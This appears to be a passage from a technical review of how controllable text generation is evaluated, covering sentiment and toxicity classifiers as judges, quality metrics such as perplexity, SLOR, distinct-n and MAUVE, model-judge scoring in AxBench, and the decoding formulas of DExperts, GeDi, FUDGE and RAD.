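GeDi is clearly the best of the three systems by either SST-2 classifier but clearly the worst by DeBERTa. It beats Prior CTG by five points when scored with T5 and loses by eleven when scored with DeBERTa, so a paper that used only one of these classifiers could have reported either result. GeDi is unusual, though, because the three classifiers' scores for each of the other eight systems were within about five points of each other.

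DeBERTa's errors probably explain much of GeDi's low score. When Lorandi and Belz tested the classifiers on Yelp reviews, DeBERTa's precision was 98.0% but its recall was only 72.9%. Apparently it was nearly always right when it labelled a review positive, but it missed more than a quarter of the positive reviews. GeDi's results fit this pattern, since its scores were almost perfect when it was asked for negative text and lower, with a large spread, when it was asked for positive text.

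DeBERTa's overall accuracy on the Yelp reviews was 85.7%, the lowest of the three classifiers, even though it was the only one trained on Yelp. Real reviews, whose labels are correct by definition, would therefore score only 85.7% by this measure. Prior CTG scored 92.3%, so its texts must be easier for DeBERTa to classify than real reviews. Their sentiment may be more blatant, which may not be what a user wants.

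The classifiers' origins may also affect the ranking. Lorandi and Belz took the DeBERTa classifier from the researchers who built Prior CTG, and it is the only one of the three that ranks Prior CTG first. GeDi was trained for sentiment on IMDb film reviews, which resemble those in SST-2. Neither fact proves that a classifier favoured a system, but both are reasons not to rank the systems with only one classifier.

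The ranking also depends on how the classifiers are combined. By average score the order is Prior CTG, DisCup, GeDi, and majority vote reverses it. The two methods can give different scores for the same texts. For example, if three classifiers each reject a different one of three texts, the average score is 67% because each classifier accepts two texts, but the majority-vote score is 100% because each text gets two of the three votes.

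An average does not show how much the classifiers disagree. GeDi's 91.2% could also have come from three scores of about 91%. When two classifiers agree, the third has no effect on a majority vote. Here, two of the classifiers were trained on SST-2 and DeBERTa correlated least with them, so the vote mostly reflects the SST-2 classifiers. Lorandi and Belz prefer the average for this reason, although it has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the SST-2 classifiers still carry two thirds of the weight. Reporting all three scores, as they did, is safest.

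However, they use the majority vote to measure joint success, because counting the texts that satisfy both attributes requires one label per attribute for each text.

### Methods that learn from the judge's data

Several steering methods were trained on the same data as the classifier that evaluates them, usually SST-2. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) trained an expert module on Amazon reviews and then for ten more epochs on SST-2, and they evaluated the results with a DistilBERT classifier also trained on SST-2. The DExperts modules were trained on SST-5, a five-grade version of the same treebank. Troshin and colleagues trained one version of their module on Amazon reviews and SST-2. They trained another to reproduce the scores of Deng and Raffel's module on Amazon text, so SST-2 influenced that version indirectly.

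Sentiment testing can be circular in the same way as toxicity testing. If the module and the judge have both learned to associate a word with approval because it is common in favourable film reviews, the module will make that word more likely and the judge will score the sentence as more positive, whatever the sentence means.

It is hard to say how much a method's closeness to the judge raises its scores. Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi on SST-5 instead of IMDb, which should have brought it closer to the judge, but its control of sentiment fell by one or two points. SST-5 gave them fewer than 5,000 reviews for each sentiment, so the small dataset could have cancelled any benefit. As in their toxicity test, they used the judge to pick the training pages for their fine-tuning baseline, which still scored only 14.2% on negative prompts.

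Quark and PPO, by contrast, train on the judge's scores for their own output. In each cycle of Quark, the model writes continuations, the judge scores them, and the program sorts them by score into five groups and marks each group with its own token. The model then trains on all the groups, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. At test time, the program supplies the token for the highest-scoring group. For sentiment, the judge is the same DistilBERT classifier that later produces the positive rate. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, used the same reward.

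Training of this kind can teach a model what people would recognise as positive text, but also the classifier's weaknesses. In *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) found an extreme case of the second problem. Their method searches for text that scores well with both a language model and a classifier by adjusting the vectors that represent the tokens. In early trials they let these vectors move freely, and most of the best-scoring solutions were garbled text, so they had to force every vector back to a real token after each step. Quark's risk is smaller because it always writes real tokens and has a penalty for drifting, but neither safeguard makes the classifier an independent judge of its output.

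Deng and Raffel note that Quark and PPO use the evaluation model during training, and Troshin and colleagues also mark them as needing feedback from the evaluation pipeline, so they belong in a separate group in any table of results. On negative prompts, Quark scores 46.6% at a perplexity of 14.5, while Deng and Raffel's method scores 35.2% at 14.6. Some of that gap may come from better control and some from a closer fit to DistilBERT, the evaluation model, whose scores cannot separate the two. Quark's training also used 85,000 prompts from the same source as the test prompts. A classifier trained on other data would help to separate these effects, but Lorandi and Belz did not include Quark or PPO in their comparison.

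### Human ratings

Human ratings suggest that Quark's advantage is at least partly real. Lu and colleagues showed people pairs of texts, one from Quark and one from another method, and asked which had more of the desired sentiment. The table shows their answers for positive steering next to Quark's lead as measured by DistilBERT.

| Compared with | Quark's lead in positive rate on negative prompts | Raters found Quark more positive | Raters found the other method more positive |
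|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 46.6 points | 58% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.4 points | 48% | 12% |
| CTRL | 27.7 points | 46% | 12% |
| GeDi | 19.8 points | 38% | 14% |
| DExperts | 10.1 points | 32% | 18% |
| PPO | 3.4 points | 16% | 6% |

The remaining pairs were ties, which made up half of the comparisons with DExperts and 78% of those with PPO. The raters' margins (the second-to-last column minus the last) shrink in the same order as the classifier's. The two orders match less closely for negative steering, where PPO's DistilBERT score was the closest to Quark's, but raters preferred Quark to PPO by 16 points and to GeDi and DExperts by only 8 points each.

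The ratings also depend on how common each attribute is. In a similar comparison for toxicity, raters found Quark less toxic than GPT-2 in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%, a margin of 14 points. For positive sentiment, the margin was 54 points, since two random continuations often differ in sentiment.

Liu and colleagues had earlier collected three ratings for each of 1,200 pairs of outputs. When the task was to steer positive prompts towards negative sentiment, raters preferred DExperts to GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM and fine-tuning between 62% and 78% of the time, while GeDi came close to DExperts. The DistilBERT classifier gave similar results, labelling 64.0% of DExperts outputs and 60.4% of GeDi outputs as negative.

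Both sets of ratings compare whole methods, and a classifier can rank methods correctly while mislabelling many individual texts. Liu and colleagues do not report how often their raters and DistilBERT agreed on the same text. The Yelp accuracy figures are only a rough substitute, because Yelp reviews are finished opinions, whereas steered continuations are often 20-token fragments that stop mid-sentence. Lorandi and Belz used only automatic scores, so their study has no human ratings with which to decide between GeDi and Prior CTG.

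## Measuring text quality and the cost of control

A sentiment classifier will probably label "wonderful wonderful wonderful wonderful" as positive, so a method that writes nothing else can have a positive rate close to 100%. A toxicity classifier would presumably label it non-toxic. A separate quality score is meant to catch such failures, but each common score misses some kinds of bad text.

### When broken text scores well

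*Air-Decoding* (2023), a paper on guided decoding, calls this failure "attribute collapse", in which fluency falls as the steering strength rises while attribute accuracy stays high. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes the same pattern in experiments that steer a model's output language. Strong interventions in the later layers kept the output in the requested language but made it more repetitive. Toxicity scores have the same weakness. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) warn in *CircuitSteer* that interventions "can appear successful simply by producing degenerate text".

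Broken text sometimes scores poorly, though. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) studied models controlled entirely through a short list of numbers, the concept code. They searched for the code that the model's built-in classifiers rated as the best match for four requested attributes. The search succeeded by that measure, but the generated reviews turned into loops or unrelated text. An outside classifier put the accuracy at 41% to 47%, compared with about 42.5% for random guessing.

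A classifier assigns a label even to nonsense. If that label is usually the requested one, nonsense scores well by accident. Because of this risk, Bing and Shao excluded one of their test sets, which contained only a single combination of attributes, from their headline figures for this method.

A failure rate needs a baseline because unsteered text can also be degenerate. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) reports on steering long passages of fiction so that a storm's intensity follows a set course. A model judge flagged 65% of passages as degenerate under steering with a fixed strength and 50% with no steering. Prompting had the lowest rate, 44%, but its passages followed the set course only weakly.

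### Perplexity

Perplexity, the most common quality score, comes from the probability that the reference model gives each token after the ones before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose a model continues "They served us" with "a cold soup", and the reference model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the reference model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

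If we replace "soup" with "borscht", and "borscht" has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20, although the sentence is just as good. In a short text, one unusual word can affect perplexity more than all the other words combined.

Repetition lowers perplexity instead, because the reference model soon assigns each repeat a high probability. If the first "wonderful" has a probability of 0.001 and each of the next nineteen has 0.95, the perplexity of the whole text is about 1.5. By this score the loop is much better than either sentence about soup, so a very low value is as much a warning as a very high one. Collapsed text can also have high perplexity; Bing and Shao's exceeded 130 on one model.

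Perplexity does not measure whether a text has the requested attribute, and it is only loosely related to what people mean by quality. For *CTRLEval*, Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022) collected human ratings of 1,320 texts from four control methods, with five ratings per text for each aspect. Perplexity under the original GPT model correlated with coherence ratings at 0.34 for sentiment-controlled text and 0.15 for topic-controlled text. Its correlations with ratings of attribute relevance were −0.02 and 0.09. Their own metric correlated better with coherence ratings, but only at 0.44 and 0.24, so it is not a good substitute for human readers either.

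### SLOR and the Falcon anomaly

The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) corrects perplexity's bias against rare words. It subtracts the log-probability that the words would have if each were drawn independently, according to how common it is:

SLOR = (1/n) (ln p(text) − ln pᵤ(text))

Here p(text) is the reference model's probability for the whole text, and pᵤ(text) is the product of the words' overall frequencies. A higher SLOR is better. Suppose that "a" makes up 2% of all words, "cold" 0.05% and "soup" 0.01%, and that "a cold soup" has a SLOR of 5.5. If "borscht" is 125 times rarer than "soup", and the model gives "a cold borscht" a probability 125 times lower, that text also scores 5.5.

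SLOR does nothing about repetition. If "wonderful" is as common as "soup", the loop of twenty scores 8.8, again better than the sentences.

Lorandi and Belz computed perplexity and SLOR for their sentiment systems and found a correlation of −0.07 across all of them. Low perplexity and high SLOR are both supposed to indicate fluent text, so the correlation should have been strongly negative. It was −0.98 without Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B, the two large models they had steered by prompting. The table shows some of their figures, and its last column adds the SLOR to the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

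| System | Perplexity | SLOR | SLOR + ln(perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 29.9 | 12.90 | 16.3 |
| DExperts | 64.9 | 11.92 | 16.1 |
| GeDi | 98.9 | 11.55 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples in the prompt | 46.8 | 12.93 | 16.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, two examples | 1,481 | 12.63 | 19.9 |
| Falcon 40B, no examples | 1,911 | 12.66 | 20.2 |
| Falcon 40B, two examples | 4,326 | 11.65 | 20.0 |

When prompted without examples, Falcon has about 30 times the perplexity of DExperts but a higher SLOR. Lorandi and Belz suggest that the reference model may assign low probability to good but less common text, or may model natural language poorly, and that SLOR fixes the problem by allowing for rare words.

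The last column makes that explanation doubtful. When one reference model supplies both scores for a text, their sum depends only on how rare the words are. The check is rough here because Lorandi and Belz averaged SLOR over two reference models, GPT-2 XL and BLOOM. But for word rarity to explain why Falcon's sum is 20.2 and DExperts' is 16.1, Falcon's words would have to be about 60 times rarer, which is implausible for ordinary English prose.

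A few extreme outputs are a more likely cause. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has 190,000, the mean is about 1,920, close to Falcon's figure. A model that returns a single odd word instead of a passage could produce a perplexity of 190,000, since there are no other words to average it out. The mean SLOR would fall by only 0.09, because SLOR uses logarithms. Averaging the logarithms of the perplexities and then exponentiating would give 22 for the same texts. A paper should therefore state which average it uses.

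GPT-2, released in 2019, does not automatically give poor scores to text from newer and much larger models, although researchers often conclude that it is too old to score them. In Lorandi and Belz's data, Llama 2 without examples has a perplexity of 46.8, lower than DExperts. The same model's perplexity reaches 1,481 when the prompt includes two examples, and GPT-2's age cannot explain that difference.

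The correlation of −0.98 is also limited because all seven remaining systems generate text with some version of GPT-2. It is good evidence that perplexity and SLOR agree on GPT-2's text, but weak evidence about anything else. For keyword control, the correlation without the large models was −1, but only two systems were left, and a line fits any two points perfectly.

There are still good reasons to distrust an old scorer such as GPT-2. Its training data lacks recent names and phrases, and its perplexity is a poor measure of whether an argument follows or a calculation is right. Two modern models can differ greatly in those respects and have the same GPT-2 perplexity. Bing and Shao still used GPT-2 Large in 2026 so that their figures would be comparable with published baselines. That is reasonable, but adding a second, newer scorer would have taken little extra effort.

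Saadatinia and colleagues divide the perplexity of steered text by that of the same model's unsteered text. A ratio of 1 means no change, and the division removes much of the mismatch between the model that writes the text and the model that scores it. For some tests they report the median, which a few extreme outputs barely affect. But the median also hardly changes if one text in ten collapses, so it should be reported with a count of the collapsed texts.

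### Distinct-n and MAUVE

Distinct-n measures variety directly. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The word "wonderful" repeated four times has a distinct-1 of 1/4 and a distinct-2 of 1/3. A list of random dictionary words scores close to 1, so these scores are useful only alongside a measure of fluency.

Distinct-n also falls as the amount of text grows, because common words and phrases repeat. In Lorandi and Belz's keyword test, BOLT had a distinct-1 of 40.5%, while no other system exceeded 11%. They report this as an advantage for BOLT, but they ran that slow method only on the 35 PPLM prompts, while the other systems also ran on thousands more. In the sentiment test, where BOLT ran on every prompt set, its distinct-1 was 7.9%, which ranked near the middle of the systems tested.

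CTRL had the best perplexity and SLOR of any system in the topic test, but its distinct-3 was 8.5%, compared with 59% to 89% for the others. Lorandi and Belz describe its output as relatively fluent despite the low diversity, but repetitive text would produce the same three scores. CTRL could also write up to 256 tokens, while the other systems stopped at 50 or 100, and longer text somewhat lowers distinct-3 regardless of quality.

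Scoring each text separately avoids the pooling problem. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) takes the shares of repeated 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams in a text, subtracts each from one and multiplies the results. Shares of 20%, 10% and 5% give 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The researchers also count a text as degenerate if it fails their n-gram filters or contains no verb. The verb check catches some broken text that is not repetitive.

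MAUVE compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection written by people. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model turns every text, human or generated, into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts all the vectors into groups. The shares of human texts in each group form a distribution P, and the shares of generated texts form a distribution Q.
3. For each weight λ between 0 and 1, the program forms the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergences KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R), where KL(P‖R) = Σ P ln(P/R).
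4. It plots the points (exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c·KL(P‖R))), with c usually set to 5. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve.

The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 if they do not overlap. It drops if a model writes only one kind of text, a problem that perplexity would not reveal. However, it does not score individual texts, and Lorandi and Belz cite work in which it was insensitive to truncated texts and some positional errors.

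MAUVE has a further problem in steering tests, because steered text is supposed to differ from ordinary text. If the clusters separate only positive from negative texts and the human collection is evenly split, a method that writes flawless, entirely positive text would have a MAUVE of about 0.28. The human collection should have the requested attribute, or successful control will register as a loss of quality.

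### Reading a trade-off curve

Each point on a trade-off curve is one steering strength, with its scores for control and quality. A method dominates another if it has better quality at every level of control that both can reach. Invented figures show what happens when neither dominates:

| Highest perplexity allowed | Control effectiveness, method A | Control effectiveness, method B |
|---|---|---|
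| 12 | 60% | 50% |
| 15 | 80% | 74% |
| 20 | 84% | 88% |

A controls better if perplexity has to stay below about 18, where the curves cross, and B controls better above that. Researchers who compared the methods at a perplexity of 15 would therefore conclude that A is better, and those who compared them at 20 would choose B, even though both groups measured correctly. An average over the whole curve would hide the crossover and would also depend on the range of strengths tested.

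Stronger steering does not always give more control. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that increasing the strength of activation steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction. When they steered an early layer, the target concept became more prominent at first and then less so. Increasing the strength beyond that turning point therefore reduced both control and relevance.

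Prompting has no strength setting, so it appears as a single point on a plot of control against text quality. An adjustable method beats it only if its curve passes on the better side of that point. Yang and colleagues made this comparison and found that no activation steering method produced both more of the target concept and fewer side effects than their main prompting baseline. Their measure of side effects covered knowledge, reasoning and safety as well as text quality.

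Many papers reduce each curve to one operating point, and the rule for choosing it can determine the result. Saadatinia and colleagues chose the strength that most reduced the target behaviour while keeping perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5 times its unsteered value. In their toxicity test on Gemma-2-2B with RealToxicityPrompts, inference-time intervention reduced the mean toxicity score most, by 0.119 at a perplexity ratio of 1.12. Their own method, CircuitSteer, reduced it by 0.113 at a ratio of 1.32. An upper limit of 1.1 would have excluded both points, and the ranking would have depended on weaker settings that are not in the results table.

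The lower limit, which is meant to exclude repetitive text, also has a problem. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can be below 0.01 only when the unsteered perplexity is above 100. Gemma's median unsteered perplexity on harmless prompts was 27.5, so even a perfect loop would have a ratio of about 0.04 and would pass. In another test by Saadatinia and colleagues, a setting with a ratio of 0.12 counted as valid. Either repetition or the removal of a few extreme outputs from the baseline could explain that value, and the ratio alone can't distinguish between them. However, they chose the limits after a model judge and people had inspected outputs on separate data, and they also used a judge to score fluency directly.

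Choosing the best strength on the same prompts used to report results also makes a method look better than it is, especially if it has many settings, because some will do well by luck. Wu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the strength on half of the instructions and testing it on the other half.

A curve drawn without an uncertainty band looks more certain than it is. One remedy is to bootstrap the curve by drawing a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, recomputing both scores at every strength, and repeating this about a thousand times. The spread of the results gives a band around the curve. Each draw should keep all of a prompt's continuations together, because 25 continuations of one prompt are not 25 independent tests. To compare two methods that ran on the same prompts, it is better to compute the difference between them in each draw than to check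 whether their bands overlap.

Such intervals can change how readers interpret a table. In Saadatinia and colleagues' tests, CircuitSteer was the only method with a valid point in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Their bootstrap found a statistically significant reduction in seven of the eight. The exception was one of the toxicity tests, with Llama on Jigsaw comments.

Scores also vary by chance for reasons other than the choice of prompts. When Bing and Shao added a penalty that kept the concept code close to those seen in training, accuracy rose by at least 8.5 points, clearly more than the 1.6 points or less that it varied across random seeds. With Llama 2, by contrast, Lorandi and Belz report a mean perplexity of 46.8 and a standard deviation of 27.2, which is too large to support a fine ranking.

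### Model judges

Perplexity, SLOR and distinct-n don't measure whether an answer addresses the question, and many researchers now have a language model grade the text. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, popularized one version of this approach. It tested steering towards 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with ten everyday instructions per concept and 14 steering strengths for each adjustable method. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: concept, relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues later adopted this scheme.

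The judge's instructions determine what the grades mean. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) instructed its judge to accept repetitive or ungrammatical text as having an attribute if a broken phrase still clearly conveyed it, and to grade fluency separately on a five-point scale. By design, text such as "wonderful wonderful" can therefore score well on the attribute and lose points only for fluency.

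A language model judge can detect failures that a toxicity score misses. Saadatinia and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini grade both toxicity and fluency over a range of steering strengths. A standard activation steering method reduced toxicity the most only where fluency dropped sharply, while CircuitSteer preserved more fluency.

Judges also have weaknesses. Wu and colleagues ran theirs at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its output partly random, so the same answer could receive different grades on different runs. They also used GPT-4o mini both as the judge and to write the training examples for the steering methods. A method that learned GPT-4o mini's preferences from those examples would have an advantage in the grading, much like the sentiment methods that trained on the judge's data. Yang and colleagues kept GPT-4o mini as the judge but used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write the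 examples.

### The harmonic mean of three grades

AxBench combines the grades for concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F) into one overall score, their harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Fluent text on the right concept that ignores the instruction, with grades of 2, 2 and 0, scores 0 even though its ordinary average is 1.33. "Wonderful wonderful" scores 0 for the same reason, so it is much harder to get a good score with broken text than to get the desired label from a classifier.

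Yang and colleagues compute the harmonic mean of the three grades for each answer, then average these scores. Averaging the grades first can hide failures. Suppose half of a method's answers ignore the concept but are otherwise perfect (0, 2, 2), and the other half are nonsense full of the concept (2, 0, 0). The average grade is 1 on all three scales, so the harmonic mean of those averages is also 1, even though no answer is acceptable. Scoring each answer first correctly gives 0.

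With three possible grades on each scale, an answer can have only five overall scores: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Of the 27 possible combinations of grades, 19 give zero. The same average can therefore describe systems that would be very different to use. An average of 0.9, roughly what prompting achieved in AxBench, could mean that 60% of answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero, or that 90% got the middle grade on every scale and the rest scored zero.

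A score of 0 also does not show what went wrong. An unsteered model gets 0 for an excellent answer that never mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and a steered model gets 0 for damaged text that repeats "bridge" until it runs out of tokens.

The formula treats the three grades alike, but steering rarely changes them by the same amount. The unsteered answer usually scores zero overall because it lacks the concept, so adding the concept raises the score a great deal, even if relevance falls somewhat. Going from (0, 2, 2) to (2, 1, 2) raises the overall score from 0 to 1.5, although the answer now responds less well to the question. Yang and colleagues' separate figures for Gemma-2-2B show how large this loss can be. Gains and losses are in grade points, relative to the unsteered model.

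| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a passage written by a model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR, activation steering in all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| HyperSteer, steering vectors from a second network | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| S-PSR, activation steering in one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

A-PSR beats this kind of prompting on the overall score but loses more than four times as much relevance. That loss might be acceptable to someone who wants the concept in as many answers as possible, but probably not to someone adjusting the tone of a customer service assistant. HyperSteer and S-PSR add almost the same amount of the concept, but S-PSR loses more than twice as much fluency.

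Researchers usually also use the overall score to choose the control strength. Wu and colleagues picked the strength with the highest overall score for each concept, so a formula that gave fluency more weight could have led to lower strengths and different answers to grade. Publishing the three grades at every strength, along with the share of answers that failed on each, would let readers apply their own weights.

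## Expert modules that guide decoding

DExperts and GeDi, which appear in several of the tables above, are guided-decoding methods. They and their successors use the same formula to change the base model's choice of next token, but differ in how the expert module produces its score.

### The shared formula

Given a prefix, the base model assigns each token v a logit z(v), and the expert module assigns it a score r(v). Troshin and colleagues write the steered logit as

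z′(v) = z(v) + β r(v) if v is in V′, and −∞ otherwise

Here β is the steering strength, and V′ is a short list of the base model's most likely tokens, chosen by top-k or nucleus sampling. Softmax turns −∞ into a probability of zero, so the next token always comes from V′.

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one candidate's score is higher than another's by d, steering multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by e^(βd).

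The short list protects fluency. An expert trained on film reviews may score "cinematic" highly in the middle of a recipe, but the program cannot pick the word if the base model left it off the list. The list also limits control, because if all 20 candidates lead to unpleasant text, the expert can only favour the least unpleasant one.

### DExperts: an expert and an anti-expert

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, an expert on text with the desired attribute and an anti-expert on text with the opposite one. The score of a token is the expert's logit z⁺ minus the anti-expert's logit z⁻:

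P(next token) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Suppose that the prefix is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", that the only candidates are "his" and "her", and that the strength α is 0.5. With invented logits, the calculation runs as follows:

| | "his" | "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's logit | 1 | 1 |
| Expert's logit | 2 | 0 |
| Anti-expert's logit | 0 | 2 |
| Expert minus anti-expert | 2 | −2 |
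| Multiplied by 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Steered logit | 2 | 0 |
| Steered probability | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The last row is e²/(e² + e⁰) = 7.39/8.39 for "his" and 1/8.39 for "her". Without steering, each word would have a probability of 0.5. At a strength of 2.0, which Liu and colleagues used for toxicity, the same logits would give "his" a probability of 0.9997.

The method is equivalent to multiplying the base model's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities from the expert and the anti-expert. Both toxicity models were trained on online comments, so both assign higher probabilities to words that are common in comments. Dividing one probability by the other cancels this bias, which is why the method uses two models.

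When Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with the base model but kept the anti-expert, the toxic rate rose from 12.8% to 19.1% and perplexity from 32 to 52. The loss was much greater for sentiment. On negative prompts, the positive rate fell from 36.4% to 4.4%, so steering away from negative text is a poor way to get positive text.

Training the experts takes little compute. On a single GPU, the smallest pair took about three hours for toxicity and about a minute for sentiment. After three minutes of training on roughly 650 toxic comments, the method reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi. Larger experts mainly improved fluency. The small pair had a higher perplexity than the large pair (38 against 32) but a slightly lower toxic rate (11.8% against 12.8%).

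### GeDi: one model with two codes

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, had earlier obtained a similar contrast from a single model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on labelled text with a code for the label at the start. This produces a class-conditional language model, which can compute the probability of a text under either code. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into the chance that the text belongs to the desired class c rather than the undesired class c̄:

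P(c | text) = P(text | c) / (P(text | c) + P(text | c̄))

Suppose a model trained on film reviews gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.02 as the first word under the positive code and 0.005 under the negative one. The probability that the text is positive is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. For "cinematic", which has a probability of 0.03 under both codes, it is 0.5. "Wonderful" therefore scores higher, even though "cinematic" is more likely to be the first word of a positive review.

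GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for each token by P(c | text)^ω, which is equivalent to using log P(c | text) as the score and ω as the steering strength. Krause and colleagues also average the evidence over the length of the text and discard some low-scoring candidates. They train the guiding model both to predict the next word and to classify the whole text correctly.

GeDi scores candidates using the logarithm of a probability, which cannot rise above zero. Once the text so far is clearly positive, nearly every candidate scores close to zero, and GeDi's steering weakens. DExperts has no such limit, so it keeps favouring positive words. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues got stronger control by combining the models' logits directly, but the two systems also had different training data and filtering rules, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

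Krause and colleagues used human raters to test GeDi on GPT-2 XL. Average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, while linguistic quality went from 3.23 to 3.44 on a four-point scale. They also had GeDi continue the openings of book chapters in a positive tone. Raters thought 2% of these continuations resembled film reviews, compared with 61% when the class-conditional model wrote alone.

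The claim that GeDi preserves quality did not hold up well in Liu and colleagues' tests. In their toxicity test, its perplexity was 60, compared with 25 for unsteered GPT-2. When they steered positive prompts towards negative text, raters found GeDi's output much less fluent and less relevant than that of DExperts. The original test always chose the most likely token, whereas Liu and colleagues sampled at random, so GeDi may work poorly with sampling.

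### FUDGE and RAD: predicting how the text will turn out

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier instead of a language model. It reads an unfinished text and predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute a. The method follows from Bayes' rule:

P(next token | prefix, a) ∝ P(a | prefix + token) × P(next token | prefix)

The program appends each of the base model's 200 most likely tokens to the prefix in turn, and multiplies the token's probability by the classifier's prediction for the resulting text. The classifier trains on every prefix of every labelled text, and each prefix carries the label of the complete text.

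Looking ahead matters for attributes that depend on later words. In one test, FUDGE had to finish a rhyming couplet with a line that ended on the tenth syllable. It needed a rhyme for "fear" and could have used "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. Yang and Klein report that 44% of FUDGE's couplets met the rules for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45% because the automatic checker was strict about old pronunciations.

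The FUDGE paper tests topic control and formality in translation. Human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's. The paper reports no results for toxicity or sentiment.

Deng and Raffel applied the same idea to both attributes in reward-augmented decoding (RAD). Their expert is GPT-2 Small with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the reward, which should lie between 0 and 1. RAD adds β times the reward to the logit, whereas FUDGE adds the logarithm of a probability. If two equally likely candidates have rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, a β of 10 gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. FUDGE would give 0.58 and 0.42 if it used the same numbers as probabilities.

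RAD also learns from partial texts. For a training text of l tokens with label y, let rₜ be the predicted reward after t tokens. The loss is

L = Σ t (rₜ − y)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

For a three-token text with a label of 1 and predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the squared errors are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, and the loss is (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.01)/6 = 0.1. Later errors get more weight, which is sensible because the first word of a review seldom shows whether the review is positive or negative.

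"The food was" can begin a favourable review or a scathing one, so no single prediction fits both. The expert minimises its loss by predicting a weighted average of the labels, so it learns how texts with this opening usually turn out. A side effect of the weighting is that shorter texts influence the average more. A three-token prefix has a weight of 3/15 in a five-token text and 3/55 in a ten-token text, so the shorter text counts almost four times as much.

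### One pass or one pass per candidate

RAD and FUDGE take each candidate token as input. To compare "his" with "her", the expert processes the prefix followed by "his" and then by "her", so k candidates require k passes. DExperts and GeDi need only one pass through each expert to cover all the candidates, because they take only the prefix as input and a language model's last layer produces a number for every token in the vocabulary at once.

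The per-candidate design is more flexible because the candidate goes through all the layers together with its context. Troshin and colleagues built a low-rank version of RAD that gives up some of this flexibility to score the whole vocabulary in one pass.

The table combines their count of the tokens an expert processes at each step with Deng and Raffel's estimates of total computation, where 1 is the computation used by the unsteered base model.

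| Method | Tokens processed per step | Cost with GPT-2 Large | Cost with LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 1 | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | 2 | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| RAD | k | 3.4 (k = 20) | 1.03 (k = 20) |

Counting only 1 pass for GeDi is generous, because Krause and colleagues describe two parallel passes, one for each control code, and Deng and Raffel also include two in their estimate.

RAD's expert processes text from left to right, so RAD can store the results for earlier tokens and process only the new token for each candidate, instead of the whole prefix again. Generating 20 tokens with 20 candidates at each step then requires processing 400 tokens rather than 4,200, ignoring the prompt. However, the stored results take up memory for every candidate, which limits how many texts a GPU can generate at once.

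The estimates in the table are based on experts of different sizes. Deng and Raffel assumed two GPT-2 Large models for DExperts but a GPT-2 Small for RAD. By their method of counting, DExperts with two GPT-2 Small experts would use about 1.24 times as much compute as the base model. RAD with 50 candidates would use more than in the table, about 7 times as much as the base model.

Generation takes longer in practice than calculated. Liu and colleagues measured 0.094 seconds per continuation for unsteered GPT-2 Large, 0.186 for DExperts with small experts and 0.334 with large ones. PPLM took 25.4 seconds, about 270 times as long as the base model, although Deng and Raffel estimated only 4 times. Running time also depends on the implementation. DExperts made generation about ten times slower in the 2026 replication by Surana and colleagues, who ran three models of equal size.

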